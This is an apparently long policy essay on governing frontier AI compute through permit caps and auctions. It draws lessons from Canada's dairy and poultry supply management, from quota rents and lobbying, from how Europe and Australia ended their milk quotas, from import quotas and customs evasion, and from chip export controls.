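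### The risk multiplier

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Joel Christoph proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute for those runs, and require permits for it. Independent evaluators would then judge each developer's safeguards. The better the safeguards, the fewer permits the developer would need per unit of compute.

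Suppose two developers each want 10 units of compute. One has a multiplier of 0.5 and needs 5 permits, while the other has a multiplier of 2 and needs 20. If permits cost $7 million each, the second developer pays $105 million more, so it has a good reason to spend on safety. Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties, and would spend part of the auction revenue on audit capacity in countries that lack it.

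The article gives no formula for the multiplier. A developer needs its permits before it trains a model, but the evaluators can't test the model until afterwards, so they would have to judge the developer by its earlier models and its plans.

### Three developers under one cap

Three invented developers help show how these rules differ. Atlas is the market leader, Birch is an efficient and careful rival, and Cedar is a start-up. Together they used 150 units of research compute last year, and each would like to use the same amount this year, but the regulator caps the total at 100.

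| Developer | Use last year | Value of each unit | Energy per unit (benchmark = 1) | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 90 | $10 million | 1.2 | 2 |
| Birch | 50 | $6 million | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cedar | 10 | $8 million | 1.0 | 1 |

Before any resale, they would get to use these amounts:

| Developer | Grandfathering | Benchmarking | Equal split | Auction | Risk-weighted auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
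| Atlas | 60 | 50.8 | 45 | 90 | 32.5 |
| Birch | 33.3 | 42.4 | 45 | 0 | 50 |
| Cedar | 6.7 | 6.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |

Under grandfathering, everyone keeps two-thirds of last year's use. Benchmarking shifts some compute from Atlas to Birch, which uses less energy. But with the normal assistance factor of 1, the three would get allowances for 147.5 units, almost as much as they used before. The regulator has to lower the factor to about 0.68 to get the total down to 100.

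The equal split is modeled on Ontario's quota exchange. Cedar gets the 10 units it wants, and Atlas and Birch divide the rest. In the ordinary auction, Atlas and Cedar outbid Birch. If the price settles at $7 million per unit, the government collects $700 million.

Risk weighting reverses the result for Birch, which needs only half a permit per unit of compute and so can pay up to $12 million for a permit. Atlas needs two permits per unit and can pay at most $5 million for each. Birch buys 25 permits, Cedar buys 10, and Atlas gets the remaining 65, enough for 32.5 units.

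If Atlas improves its safeguards and earns a multiplier of 0.5, the three developers need only 80 permits to use all 150 units, and the cap of 100 no longer limits anyone. A regulator who cares only about safeguards may accept this, but one who wants to slow development would have to withdraw permits as multipliers fell, or never let a multiplier go below 1.

If grandfathered permits can be resold, Birch would rather sell its permits for $7 million each than use them for work worth $6 million. It sells 30 units to Atlas and 3.3 to Cedar, and all three end up with the same compute as in the ordinary auction. But Birch now makes $233 million, Atlas pays $210 million instead of $630 million, and Cedar pays $23 million instead of $70 million. All three developers prefer grandfathering, while the public loses the $700 million the auction would have raised. An industry asked to accept a cap would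 therefore want its first permits free, as Canadian farmers got theirs.

### How Google shares out its chips

Google already rations AI chips among its own teams. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme et al., 2026) describes a system that allocates several hundred thousand chips for training. Previously, managers divided chips among business units every three or six months, and teams that needed more in between had to negotiate.

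Teams now pay with internal credits. Senior managers decide how much purchasing power, called market weight, each business unit gets. Each unit's managers then issue credits to their teams. If a unit issues twice as many credits, each one is worth half as much, so a unit can't get more chips by issuing more credits.

An automated program bids for each team, and the market recalculates its prices about once a minute. A team gets either the number of chips it asked for or the number its bid can buy, whichever is smaller:

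chips = min(demand, bid / price)

Suppose three teams bid 60, 40 and 20 credits and ask for up to 80, 30 and 50 chips. If 110 chips are available, the price is 1 credit per chip and the teams get 60, 30 and 20. If Google then takes 30 chips away to serve customers, the price rises to 1.5 credits and the teams get 40, 26.7 and 13.3, with no need to negotiate over whose chips to take.

Sivan and colleagues compared two large pools of the same type of chip. Jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the marketplace and 75% in the conventional pool. The difference was larger for work given priority through credits or managers' allocations, at about 87% in the marketplace and 42% in the conventional pool, with the rest going to jobs that ran on spare chips. New chips also filled up faster in the marketplace. The researchers built the system they were measuring and didn't assign teams to the pools at random,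 so some of the gap may come from the kind of work each pool did.

A regulator capping compute would have to be careful about copying this success, because if the cap counts chips, a market that raises their use from 75% to 93% allows 24% more computing under the same cap. A cap on chip-hours used would avoid this.

The clear advantage of credits over dollars is that a rich developer can't simply buy more of them. A regulator could give each developer an income of credits to bid for computing time. But someone would still have to set the market weights. Google's managers can do that because all the teams work for the same company, whereas a regulator would have to decide how much Atlas deserves compared with Birch.

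### Competing for electricity in British Columbia

British Columbia rations electricity, another input to AI, among separately owned companies. In October 2025 its government announced that AI companies and other data centres would have to compete for new grid connections, while mines, gas producers and other traditional industries would not. It set aside 300 megawatts for AI and 100 for other data centres over the first two years. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 300 megawatts could run roughly 200,000 of them.

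The province wants to protect its power supply, not slow AI down, and a company that loses the competition can build elsewhere. But the method is useful for a regulator who wants to consider more than price, because officials can compare whole projects, including what each would do for the province, while Alberta's quota exchange allocates quota by bids alone.

### Dividing a total that only a few can use

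Canada's rules for dividing quota work partly because the country has thousands of farms that are much alike. A dairy farmer who loses 3% of their quota keeps slightly fewer cows. Their milk is pooled with everyone else's, and it hardly matters to consumers which farm produced it.

There are only a few frontier AI developers, and it matters a great deal which of them gets the compute. Suppose a frontier training run takes 70 units. Atlas could do it under an ordinary auction, but no developer could under the other four rules in the table. The equal split would hand out all 100 units and still prevent the run. Someone who wants to pace AI might welcome that, but Atlas could then buy 25 units from Birch and do the run anyway. A regulator who wanted to prevent the run would also need a per-run limit or restrictions on resale.

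Large runs also complicate the auction. If Atlas bids for permits one at a time and wins only 60, it has paid for permits it can't use for its planned run. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes a remedy, the combinatorial auction, in which companies bid for packages, such as an uninterrupted block of computing time. Atlas could then bid $700 million for all 70 units or none. If Birch also insisted on all 50 of its units, the auctioneer would accept Atlas and Cedar and leave 20 units unsold. Google's marketplace doesn't allow such bids, and in about 1% of cases a team has enough quota but the free chips don't form the connected block it needs.

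A small market is also easier to manipulate. The proof by Sivan and colleagues that their marketplace is efficient assumes that no single team can noticeably affect prices, but Atlas could. It might pay more for a permit than the compute is worth, just to keep Birch from getting it. Canadian boards discourage this sort of hoarding by fining farmers who don't fill their quota. An AI regulator could cancel unused permits and issue them to someone else, but then more of the permitted compute would get used. If the goal is to slow AI development, idle permits help as long as nobody is hoarding them to shut out rivals.

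Ontario's quota loans to new farmers might carry over better to AI compute. If a regulator gave Cedar permits outright, Cedar could sell them to Atlas the next day, whereas loaned permits would stay with Cedar or return to the regulator. The loans would have to be much shorter than Ontario's, since a developer that is still a newcomer after ten years has probably failed.

Developers could also take turns, like the new farmers waiting for their month on the Ontario exchange. With 100 units a year and 70 units per run, one developer could do a frontier run each year, leaving 30 units for everyone's smaller experiments. But the third developer in line would wait two years, and by then its existing model may be almost worthless. It would be tempted to cheat, or to merge with the developer that went first.

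The three could avoid the wait by pooling their permits for a joint run and sharing the model. But all three would then depend on one model, and any flaw the developers missed would be in every copy.

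## What happens when quota becomes valuable property

The first Canadian dairy farmers to hold quota got it free. By September 2026, farmers in Alberta were paying $65,750 a unit, according to Alberta Milk's *August 2026 Summary* (2026). They pay because the national limit keeps the price of milk above the cost of producing a little more of it, and economists call the difference quota rent.

One unit lets a farm ship 365 kilograms of butterfat a year. If each kilogram sells for $3.29 more than it costs to produce, the rent is about $1,200 a year. To work out what a buyer would pay for that income, let *R* be the yearly rent, *r* the return the buyer could earn elsewhere, and *p* the chance each year that the government abolishes the system. After a year, a buyer who paid *V* has received *R* and, with probability 1 − *p*, still holds quota worth *V*. The purchase does as well as the alternative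 if

(1 + *r*)*V* = *R* + (1 − *p*)*V*

which simplifies to

*V* = *R* / (*r* + *p*)

A unit of quota that earns a rent of $1,200 a year is worth $24,000 at a 5% return if there is no chance of abolition. A 3% yearly chance of abolition cuts its value to $15,000.

Ontario's price ceiling is also $24,000, but farmers there would pay more. Dairy Farmers of Ontario's *Quota Exchange May 2026* (2026) lists 1,978 farmers bidding for 26,154 units and 18 farmers offering 138. The board cancelled that month's exchange.

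Alberta's prices give a rough idea of how safe farmers think the system is. A year's worth of credits costs about $6,300 per unit, which is 9.6% of September's quota price. If farmers could earn 5% elsewhere, the other 4.6 points would be their estimate of the yearly chance of abolition. The true rent is probably lower than $6,300, because a farmer with surplus milk already in the tank will pay a lot for a credit. But this calculation also leaves out the free increases that quota holders get as demand grows.

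Farmers were more nervous in the early 1990s, when world trade talks threatened supply management. *Reforming Canada's Dairy Supply Management Scheme and the Consequences for International Trade* (van Kooten, 2018) cites an estimate that they discounted future rents by 20–49% a year. At those rates, an annual rent of $1,200 is worth only $2,400 to $6,000. The talks ended in 1994 with supply management still in place, and quota prices rose sharply.

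*Free Up Our Food Supply* (Robson and Busby, 2010) values all Canadian quota at $28 billion in 2008, three times as much as in 1995. The Fraser Institute's *Trudeau government enforces price-gouging for chicken and eggs* gives a later figure of $37.5 billion, or about $2.5 million per farm. Both figures are plausible, though they come from think tanks that oppose supply management. The 2024–25 milk quota alone works out to about 1.16 million units, which would be worth $28 billion at Ontario's capped price and $76 billion at Alberta's.

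### The transitional gains trap

Suppose a farmer got 100 units of quota free in the 1970s and earned a rent of $120,000 a year from them. The farmer retires and sells them for $2.4 million. The buyer borrows all of it at 5% and pays $120,000 a year in interest, which uses up the rent. The buyer earns no more than a farmer in an ordinary business, although Canadians still pay the higher price for milk. If the government then abolishes quotas, the rent disappears but the buyer still owes $2.4 million.

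The economist Gordon Tullock described this problem in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). He argues that many programmes meant to help an industry give a one-time gain to whoever is in it at the start. The price of entry then rises until later entrants earn only normal profits, but ending the programme would cause them large losses. So most of the people who defend the system today are not the ones who got rich from it.

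The trap is a little weaker when buyers expect that quota might be abolished. A farmer who pays $15,000 for quota that yields $1,200 a year in rent earns 8%, and the three percentage points above the normal 5% compensate for the risk of abolition. A government that abolished quota could fairly argue that the farmer had already received some compensation.

Taxi licences work in much the same way. In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, Kay (2004) thought New York could no longer deregulate its cabs because that would wipe out the savings of drivers who owned their licences. Kay also doubted that phasing out the licences would help, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. A decade later, ride-hailing companies such as Uber found a way to operate without the licences. Living Economics, a teaching website, describes how licence prices collapsed and lenders foreclosed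 on many licence loans. AI compute permits could lose their value just as suddenly if developers found enough chips outside the cap.

### What consumers pay

Most estimates of what supply management costs consumers start from the difference between Canadian and American food prices. *Milked and Feathered* (Cardwell, Lawley and Xiang, 2015) combines these price gaps with a statistical model of how families change their purchases when prices change. *Supply Management Is Impoverishing Canadians* (Giguère and Lambie, 2026), written for the MEI, a free-market think tank, uses a simpler method. It compares the price of a basket of milk, eggs and chicken in Canada and the American Midwest, and puts the difference at $224 per person per year.

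| Estimate | Yearly cost to the poorest households | Yearly cost to the richest households |
|---|---|---|
| Cardwell and colleagues, 2015 | $339 (2.3% of income) | $554 (0.5%) |
| Giguère and Lambie, 2026 | $279 (1.25%) | $1,142 (0.33%) |

Doyon, Bergeron and Tamini (2017), in *Policy relevance of applied economist*, object that the 2015 study used prices from 2011, when the Canadian dollar was unusually strong and American food therefore looked cheap. The average price gap in the study was 43%. It would have been 17% at the average exchange rate from 1990 to 2015, and 9% at the September 2016 rate. They also found that foods outside supply management cost more in Canada, including ground beef (50% more) and apples (13% more). All three researchers work with a university research chair on the egg industry.

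Cardwell, Lawley and Xiang (2018) replied, in a paper also titled *Milked and Feathered*, that large gaps remained at other exchange rates and that they found no systematic gap for other foods. The two sides disagree about the size of the cost, but even a small gap would take a larger share of poorer families' income, because they spend more of that income on food.

Farmers gain less from the quota than consumers lose. Van Kooten cites an estimate from the late 1980s that tightening the dairy quota a little more would have brought farmers only about 30 cents for each extra dollar it cost consumers. The quota prevented production that consumers wanted and farmers could have supplied at a profit.

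### The case for the system

The National Farmers Union, which represents Canadian farmers, argues that supply management prevents wide swings in price and supply without massive subsidies. Before it existed, milk processors could refuse a farmer's milk and wait, knowing it would soon spoil. Pierre Lampron, then president of Dairy Farmers of Canada, says Americans pay for their milk twice, at the store and through taxes (*DFC responds to Globe and Mail on supply management*). Lawrence Herman, a trade lawyer who opposes supply management, agrees that Americans also pay through taxes. In a May 2026 memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, he puts American government payments to dairy farmers at billions of dollars a year.

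Defenders of supply management have their best recent example in bird flu. Canadian eggs cost about $1 a dozen more than American ones on average between 2017 and 2025, but in February 2025 they cost $3.52 less, according to RBC. By that July, the disease had affected 174 million birds in the United States and about 14 million in Canada. RBC partly credits Canada's smaller and more scattered farms, which supply management helps preserve. The number of dairy farms fell by 11% in Canada between 2016 and 2021, compared with 34% in the United States.

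These benefits are real, and comparing average prices misses the value of stable prices. But the benefits don't require quota to cost $65,750 a unit. The National Farmers Union itself wants governments and boards to lower the price of quota for the next generation of farmers.

### Lobbying, compensation and Bill C-202

A farmer with $2.5 million in quota has far more reason to write to a member of Parliament than a Canadian who loses $224 a year. Robson and Busby point out that lenders also have a stake, because farmers borrow against their quota. Herman describes the dairy farmers' lobby as the best funded in the country, with a budget many times that of the Canadian Chamber of Commerce.

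Politicians have responded. In 2005 the House of Commons voted unanimously to ask the government not to give up any protection for these industries in trade talks. The Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, introduced a bill in 2022 to turn that position into law. Schwanen, Robson and Bafale, in *Don't Let the Dairy Lobby Win this Fight*, urged the Senate to stop the bill, and it never became law. Its successor, Bill C-202, became law in June 2025. It bars the foreign minister from giving other countries more access to Canada's dairy, poultry and egg markets in trade agreements. Herman attributes it to aggressive lobbying by the dairy industry. Parliament can still repeal the law, but would have to do so publicly, and farmers would notice.

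When earlier trade deals let more imports into Canada, the government compensated farmers and processors. RBC puts these payments at $4.8 billion, at a time when imports made up roughly 4% of the dairy market. Processors hold no production quota but still received compensation, including up to $333 million from a single dairy fund listed in the Government of Canada's *Compensation for Supply-Managed Sectors*. Canadians therefore also pay for supply management through taxes.

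This would be a serious problem for an AI cap. A regulator might have to cut the compute quota by more than half every year just to offset better methods. If developers saw their permits as property, they could demand compensation for every cut.

### How Europe and Australia ended milk quotas

The European Union introduced milk quotas in 1984 because it was spending heavily to store surplus butter and milk powder or sell them abroad at a loss. Ending the quotas took more than a decade. From 2004, the EU cut the price at which it bought surplus butter by a quarter over four years and paid farmers to make up part of the difference. It also raised the quotas in steps before abolishing them in 2015.

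Gradually raising the quotas destroys their value before anyone abolishes them. Once farmers hold more quota than they want to use, the rent is zero, so they lose little when quotas end. But van Kooten notes that the European payments later raised the price of farmland, so new farmers who no longer had to buy quota paid more for land instead.

Australia moved faster. Its quotas covered only fresh milk, so farmers who sold milk for cheese or powder had no quota to protect, and the industry's own council proposed deregulation in 1999. The government ended price support soon afterwards and paid farmers every quarter for eight years. It gave more to the regions that stood to lose most and to farmers who had bought quota recently, who are the main victims of Tullock's trap.

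Robson and Busby proposed a slower exit for Canada, in which provinces would sell extra quota every year for 20 years until quota became worthless. They estimated that the announcement alone would cut the value of dairy quota from $21 billion to about $10 billion. Much of that loss comes from their 4% discount rate, which gives heavy weight to rents more than 20 years away. At 10%, close to the rate implied by Alberta's prices, 20 years of steady rent is worth 85% as much as rent that lasts forever. Farmers who already doubt that the system will last would therefore lose less from a fixed end date than Kay's argument implies.

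Buying out the holders can also fail to reduce production. Ontario spent $286 million to buy back tobacco quota, but farmers could still grow tobacco without it, and production rose afterwards. A government that paid an AI developer to give up its compute permits would need a separate rule to keep the developer from using the chips anyway.

Europe's method works by letting everyone produce as much as they like, so it would suit an AI cap only once regulators no longer feared what developers might build. Until then, a government that wanted to get rid of valuable permits would have to buy them back or let them expire.

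### Which way AI developers would push

In the previous section's example, a cap of 100 units of research compute led to a permit price of $7 million a year. If the permits are permanent and buyers expect a 5% return, all 100 are worth $14 billion. Atlas, the market leader, gets 60 of them free under grandfathering, and those are worth $8.4 billion. If buyers see a 20% chance each year that the cap will end, the total falls to $2.8 billion, but Atlas could still borrow a good deal against its share.

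AI permits would probably be harder to value than milk quota. If the rent grows at a rate *g*, the formula becomes roughly *R* / (*r* + *p* − *g*). Better methods could greatly raise the value of each unit of compute every year, and once *g* reaches *r* + *p*, the formula no longer gives a sensible answer. Buyers would have to guess when the growth would stop, and lenders would share the losses if buyers guessed wrong.

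Farmers as a group want a low total quota. Canadians buy nearly as much milk when it costs more, so a smaller quota can raise farmers' profits. The estimate of 30 cents on the dollar means that dairy farmers would still have gained from a further cut, so something restrained them or the boards, though those figures are nearly 40 years old.

AI developers would agree less about the total quota. Suppose the three invented developers keep their shares under grandfathering, cannot trade, and need 70 units for a frontier training run. Atlas has 60% of the quota, so it needs a total of at least 117. Birch has a third and needs 210, while Cedar has a fifteenth and needs 1,050. Atlas would therefore lobby to raise the cap from 100 to 117 or somewhat more, then oppose any increase that reached 210, and it could present both positions as concern for safety.

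A cap on the compute used to serve customers, like the one Bornstein and Bedi propose, would make developers' position more like the farmers'. With fewer answers for sale, each would sell for more, and every company could gain from a tighter limit. Under either kind of cap, established developers would like rules that keep newcomers out. They might prefer such rules to a cash subsidy, since newcomers could claim a share of the subsidy.

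People who want to slow AI for decades might find valuable permits useful. Canada's system has survived 50 years of criticism from economists partly because so many farmers would lose from its repeal, and an AI cap might also last longer if wealthy permit holders defended it. But those holders would care about their permits rather than the danger from AI, and would resist ending the cap after the danger had passed.

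### Keeping permits from becoming property

Developers have less reason to defend a permit that expires, because it is worth less. At a 5% return, a right to $1,200 a year is worth about $5,200 if it lasts five years, compared with $24,000 if it is permanent. If a fifth of the permits expired each year, developers could still plan their data centres a few years ahead. But expiry would do little to reduce a permit's value if the regulator always renewed it for free, because investors would expect the renewals and include their value in the developer's share price.

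Auctions take away the windfall, but if the permits were permanent, every developer would start out like Tullock's later entrants, with a large debt and a strong reason to oppose repeal. Auctions work much better when the permits are short-term.

Permit auctions can also give the government or the public a financial stake in how many permits are issued. Under Plan A, the auction revenue would pay for the Citizen's Dividend. If the regulator halved the number of new permits for safety reasons, the permit price would have to double to keep the dividend the same. Most voters could then be caught in Tullock's trap, because they would rely on the dividend to live. A government could weaken the link between the dividend and the number of permits by paying a fixed dividend out of general taxes.

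If permits were non-transferable, developers could not sell them and lenders could not easily seize them. But buyers could still get permits by acquiring the whole company, as Ontario farmers buy whole farms, and the company would have as much reason as before to lobby for a larger share. The rule would also keep compute with whoever had it first, even if a newcomer could use it better.

An independent body could set the total, but it might come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Canada took few precautions against this when the 1972 act gave producers a majority on the supervising council. An AI regulator could bar its members from owning shares in AI companies or working for them soon after leaving, and could draw its budget from general taxes instead of permit sales. It would still depend on developers for much of its information about the models.

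Those rules would not have stopped Bill C-202, because Parliament passed it, not a marketing board. Developers who failed to persuade an independent regulator could also turn to the legislature. A law that made the compute cap hard for politicians to change would offer some protection, but it would also make it harder to lower a cap that was too high.

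## Controlling what crosses the border

Alberta's dairy farmers would not pay $65,750 for a unit of quota if Canadian shops could freely stock cheap American butter and cheese. Unlimited imports would also defeat the purpose of the quota. If the boards cut the milk quota by 10% and nothing limited imports, shops would make up the difference with cheese from Wisconsin. Canadians would eat as much as before, and the cut would only have moved production abroad. Economists call this leakage, and in this example it is 100%.

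People could get around a national cap on AI compute by renting chips in another country, switching to a foreign AI service, or downloading a foreign model. Only some of these methods involve a physical product that customs officers could stop.

### How a tariff-rate quota works

Canada charges its high tariffs only on imports above each tariff-rate quota. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada's supply-managed tariff rate quotas (TRQs)* explains that the department runs these quotas under the Export and Import Permits Act.

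The duty on cheddar is 2.84 cents a kilogram within the quota and 245.5% above it, according to *Dairy, Eggs, Honey*, an online copy of the Canadian tariff. Suppose foreign cheddar costs $6 a kilogram at the border and similar Canadian cheddar sells for $11:

| Per kilogram | Within the quota | Above the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the border | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Duty | $0.03 | $14.73 |
| Landed price | $6.03 | $20.73 |
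| Gain or loss if sold at $11 | +$4.97 | −$9.73 |

A tariff of about 83% would be enough to make the extra imports unprofitable. The actual tariff is almost three times as high, so these imports would be profitable only if the foreign price fell below about $3.18. This margin protects farmers when exchange rates move or foreign farmers have a surplus to get rid of.

Some products also have a minimum duty. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Customs Tariff* (2026) lists the duty on skim and low-fat milk as 7.5% within the quota and 241% above it, with an above-quota minimum of $34.50 a hectolitre. If foreign milk cost only $10 a hectolitre, the minimum duty would be 345% of the price.

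The $4.97 is a quota rent like the one farmers earn, but it goes to the importer. A company allowed to import 1,000 tonnes would make about $5 million a year before its other costs. Mussell (2026) notes in *A Slice of the Market*, a C.D. Howe Institute paper, that import allocations can therefore become valuable assets.

Canada has eight separate cheese quotas under four sets of trade commitments. Mussell gives the volumes for 2025:

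| Agreement and type of cheese | Quota (tonnes) | Imports (tonnes) | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization, all types | 20,412 | 20,224 | 99.1% |
| European Union, all types | 16,000 | 15,580 | 97.4% |
| European Union, industrial | 1,700 | 1,054 | 62.0% |
| Pacific agreement, all types | 3,698 | 3,587 | 97.0% |
| Pacific agreement, industrial | 8,153 | 254 | 3.1% |
| Pacific agreement, mozzarella and prepared | 2,958 | 1,330 | 45.0% |
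| North American agreement, all types | 6,250 | 6,116 | 97.9% |
| North American agreement, industrial | 6,250 | 4,666 | 74.7% |

Industrial cheese is cheese that food companies buy in bulk as an ingredient. Importers leave most of the Pacific agreement's industrial cheese quota unused, partly because negotiators set it when the United States, a huge dairy exporter, still planned to join, and didn't change it after the United States withdrew.

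These volumes don't follow Canadian demand. If Canadians ate less cheese, the dairy commission would have to take the whole reduction out of Canadian farmers' quota. One of the chicken import quotas was more flexible in 2018, when Heminthavong described it as 39.9 million kilograms or 7.5% of domestic production, whichever was greater. A country that capped its own AI services and admitted some foreign ones could set imports as a percentage of the cap, so that the two would shrink together. It would have to leave out a minimum volume like the one in the chicken quota, though, or imports would stop shrinking once they reached it.

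### From import limits to tariffs

When supply management began, Canada limited the quantity of imports. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty at the time, banned most such limits, but Article XI let governments restrict imports of a farm or fishery product where necessary to enforce limits on domestic producers. They were not supposed to use this exception to reduce imports' share of the market below what it would otherwise have been.

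A GATT exception suited supply management because it let Canada limit farm imports only if it also limited its own farmers' production. But the exception was narrow. In 1989, after a complaint from the United States, a GATT panel ruled against Canada's limits on imports of ice cream and yogurt. Canada's quotas restricted the production of raw milk, and the panel did not consider ice cream and yogurt similar enough to raw milk to qualify.

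Canada tried to strengthen the exception in the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). It failed, and the WTO's agriculture agreement, which took effect in 1995, made members convert their import limits into tariffs. The new tariffs could start high enough to cover the old gap between domestic and world prices. Rich countries had to cut each tariff by at least 15% over six years, but Canada's were still high enough to keep out almost everything above the quotas. The United States argued that the North American Free Trade Agreement did not allow the new tariffs on American goods, but a panel ruled for Canada in 1996.

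Canada no longer has to show that its import controls support a limit on domestic production. However, trading partners can now bargain over the size of each import quota, and they have usually won increases. Heminthavong lists some of the concessions. The European Union got access for about 17,700 tonnes of cheese. Under the North American agreement that took effect in 2020, Canada agreed to raise the quota for table eggs from 1.67 million dozen to 10 million dozen by the sixth year, and the chicken quota from 47,000 tonnes to 57,000.

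Article XI's exception would have suited an AI cap, because it let a country restrict imports only if it also restricted its own production. But it covered only farm and fishery products, so a government that wanted to protect an AI cap would probably have to justify its import limits on national security grounds instead.

### Who may import the cheese

Global Affairs Canada gives most cheese import quota to Canadian processors (companies that make cheese) and distributors, in proportion to their market share the previous year. Farmers generally can't apply. Mussell explains that the government favours processors because imports hurt them most. Provincial boards ration milk among cheese plants, and a plant that doesn't use its allocation can lose it. A processor that loses sales to imports may therefore lose some of its milk supply too.

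Exporters object that giving import quota to processors lets their competitors decide which cheese to import. A processor has little reason to bring in premium American cheese that would compete with its own best brands. It may prefer to import a plainer cheese, or use the quota to move products between its own American and Canadian plants. American cheesemakers can therefore feel shut out even when 98% of the quota is used.

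The United States brought a formal complaint in 2021, and a panel agreed that Canada had wrongly reserved part of its dairy quotas for processors. Canada then opened these quotas to other dairy businesses, such as distributors, but not to retailers (Khan, 2026, *Why is the U.S. mad about who sells cheese in Canada?*). The Americans complained again, and in 2023 a second panel ruled for Canada.

New Zealand did better under the Pacific agreement, where a panel found that Canada had broken its obligations by giving processors priority and keeping out other eligible companies. The two countries settled in 2025. Global Affairs Canada's *Message to industry* (2026) announced a new rule that applies to a Pacific dairy quota when importers leave more than 40% of it unused for three years in a row. The allocation rules for American and WTO import quotas did not change.

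AI developers could have the same conflict of interest. If the companies that held domestic compute permits also held the licences to sell foreign AI services, they would have an incentive to choose services that didn't compete with their own. A regulator could avoid this by letting foreign developers sell directly, or by giving the licences to companies that don't develop AI.

### The 2026 dispute with the United States

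In July 2026 President Trump reopened the argument over retailers. The White House's *Imposing Additional Duties to Offset Canadian Discrimination* (2026) points out that Canadian retailers can hold quota for European cheese but not for American cheese. It imposed duties of 50% on certain Canadian goods from August 19 under section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, a provision no president had used before. Together with two similar actions on cars and alcohol, it covered about $20 billion of Canadian exports, or 5% of what Canada sells to the United States, according to ABC News' *Trump says US and Canada have a trade deal* (2026).

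Mussell calls the American argument "disingenuous", because the United States knew about the European rules when it signed its own agreement and could have asked for the same, but he accepts that American exporters may be losing premium sales. The C.D. Howe Institute has published several attacks on supply management, so it isn't a natural ally of the dairy farmers. Letting retailers import the cheese would probably not violate Bill C-202, since the total quota would stay the same.

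On August 19 the two governments seemed close to a deal. Trump said Canada's tariffs on American farmers would fall to zero, while a senior Canadian official said supply management was "not on the table". The law firm Gowling WLG's *Section 338 tariffs take effect* says Canada was reportedly willing to make administrative changes for dairy as part of a wider deal. But the talks collapsed on August 21, and the 50% tariffs took effect, according to S&P Global's *US, Canada trade talks collapse as 50% tariffs take effect* (2026).

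Canada retaliated in September with tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on President Trump's Response to Canada's Continued Retaliation* (2026), the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, accused Canada of walking away from "a near-final trade deal". The United States then banned some Canadian dairy products, alcohol and motorcycles from September 29.

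*Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* (Percival, 2026) reports that, by December 2, Canadian officials were hoping for a preliminary deal around the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. The North American agreement is also less secure because the United States declined to extend it at a review in July. It will now expire in 2036 unless all three members agree to renew it.

Dairy is a small part of trade between Canada and the United States, and the Americans sell more of it than they buy. Dairy Farmers of Canada puts American dairy exports to Canada at C$1.06 billion in 2025 and Canadian dairy exports to the United States at C$391 million. Mussell puts the American exports much lower, at around US$400 million. A disagreement about who may import 6,250 tonnes of cheese nevertheless helped to bring tariffs on goods other than dairy, including hockey sticks and tongue depressors.

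A country that kept out foreign AI should expect similar retaliation against unrelated exports. A good legal case might not prevent it, since Canada faced retaliation even after winning a dispute over these allocation rules in 2023.

### Smuggled cheese and relabelled chicken

A high tariff makes smuggling profitable. In 2012 police in Ontario's Niagara region charged three men, including a serving police officer, over a scheme to smuggle roughly C$200,000 worth of cheese and other food from the United States and sell it to restaurants. In the cheddar example, a smuggler would earn up to $5,000 from a van carrying a tonne of cheese. That is enough to tempt a few people, but Canadians eat far too much cheese for vans to supply a large share of it.

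Importers can get large amounts of restricted chicken through customs by declaring it as something else. Canada restricts imports of ordinary chicken but not of spent fowl, which are hens too old to lay well. Chicken Farmers of Canada, which represents the producers, calculated that in 2012 Canada imported slightly more spent fowl from the United States than the Americans had produced. The group has an interest in tighter controls, but imports could hardly exceed production if they were labelled honestly. Customs officers can't easily tell the two kinds of meat apart by sight, so researchers at Trent University in Ontario developed a DNA test.

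Other importers avoid high tariffs by changing the product instead of the label. The Canada Border Services Agency charges 244% on over-quota imports of bulk baking mixes and doughs with more than 25% butterfat, so a mix with 24% falls outside that category. In the 1990s, ice cream makers imported a blend of 49% butter oil and 51% sugar because high dairy tariffs applied only to blends that were at least half dairy.

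Milk protein caused a larger dispute. American companies filtered milk into a concentrated liquid called diafiltered milk, which customs classified as a protein ingredient and admitted duty-free. Canadian cheesemakers could then use it in place of domestic skim milk, which was already in surplus. In 2016 and 2017, dairy boards responded by offering processors cheaper Canadian milk for protein ingredients. Americans complained that this took away their sales, and Canada promised in the North American agreement to eliminate the new price classes, as Heminthavong notes.

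Some gaps remain. HTS Hub's *2026 Canada Customs Tariff and excise* (2026), a third-party copy of the tariff, lists whey-protein concentrates classed as milk albumin at 6.5%, or free if they come from the US. These imports would not show up under butterfat quotas either, because they are mostly protein.

Nvidia has already designed chips to fall just outside a trade rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia made versions with slower connections, including the H800, and sold them legally in China until new rules restricted those too a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

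### Chips: control at the exporting end

Canada controls dairy when it is imported because many countries could supply it, but AI chips come from so few suppliers that governments can control their export. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory AI chips need. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

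The United States has used this position mainly to keep advanced chips from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and published a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. The remaining countries each got an allocation.

The rule measured allocations in total processing performance, a unit that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. A typical country could import 790 million units between 2025 and 2027. One H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the allocation came to roughly 50,000 H100s. Companies that met strict security standards and countries that signed an agreement with Washington could get more.

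Like Canada's tariff-rate quotas, the rule set a volume for each country and counted imports against it. It also exempted small purchases, much as Ontario exempts anyone with fewer than 100 hens. A buyer could get up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using the national allocation, so 30 shell companies could together have bought 51,000 chips a year, slightly more than a country's whole three-year allowance.

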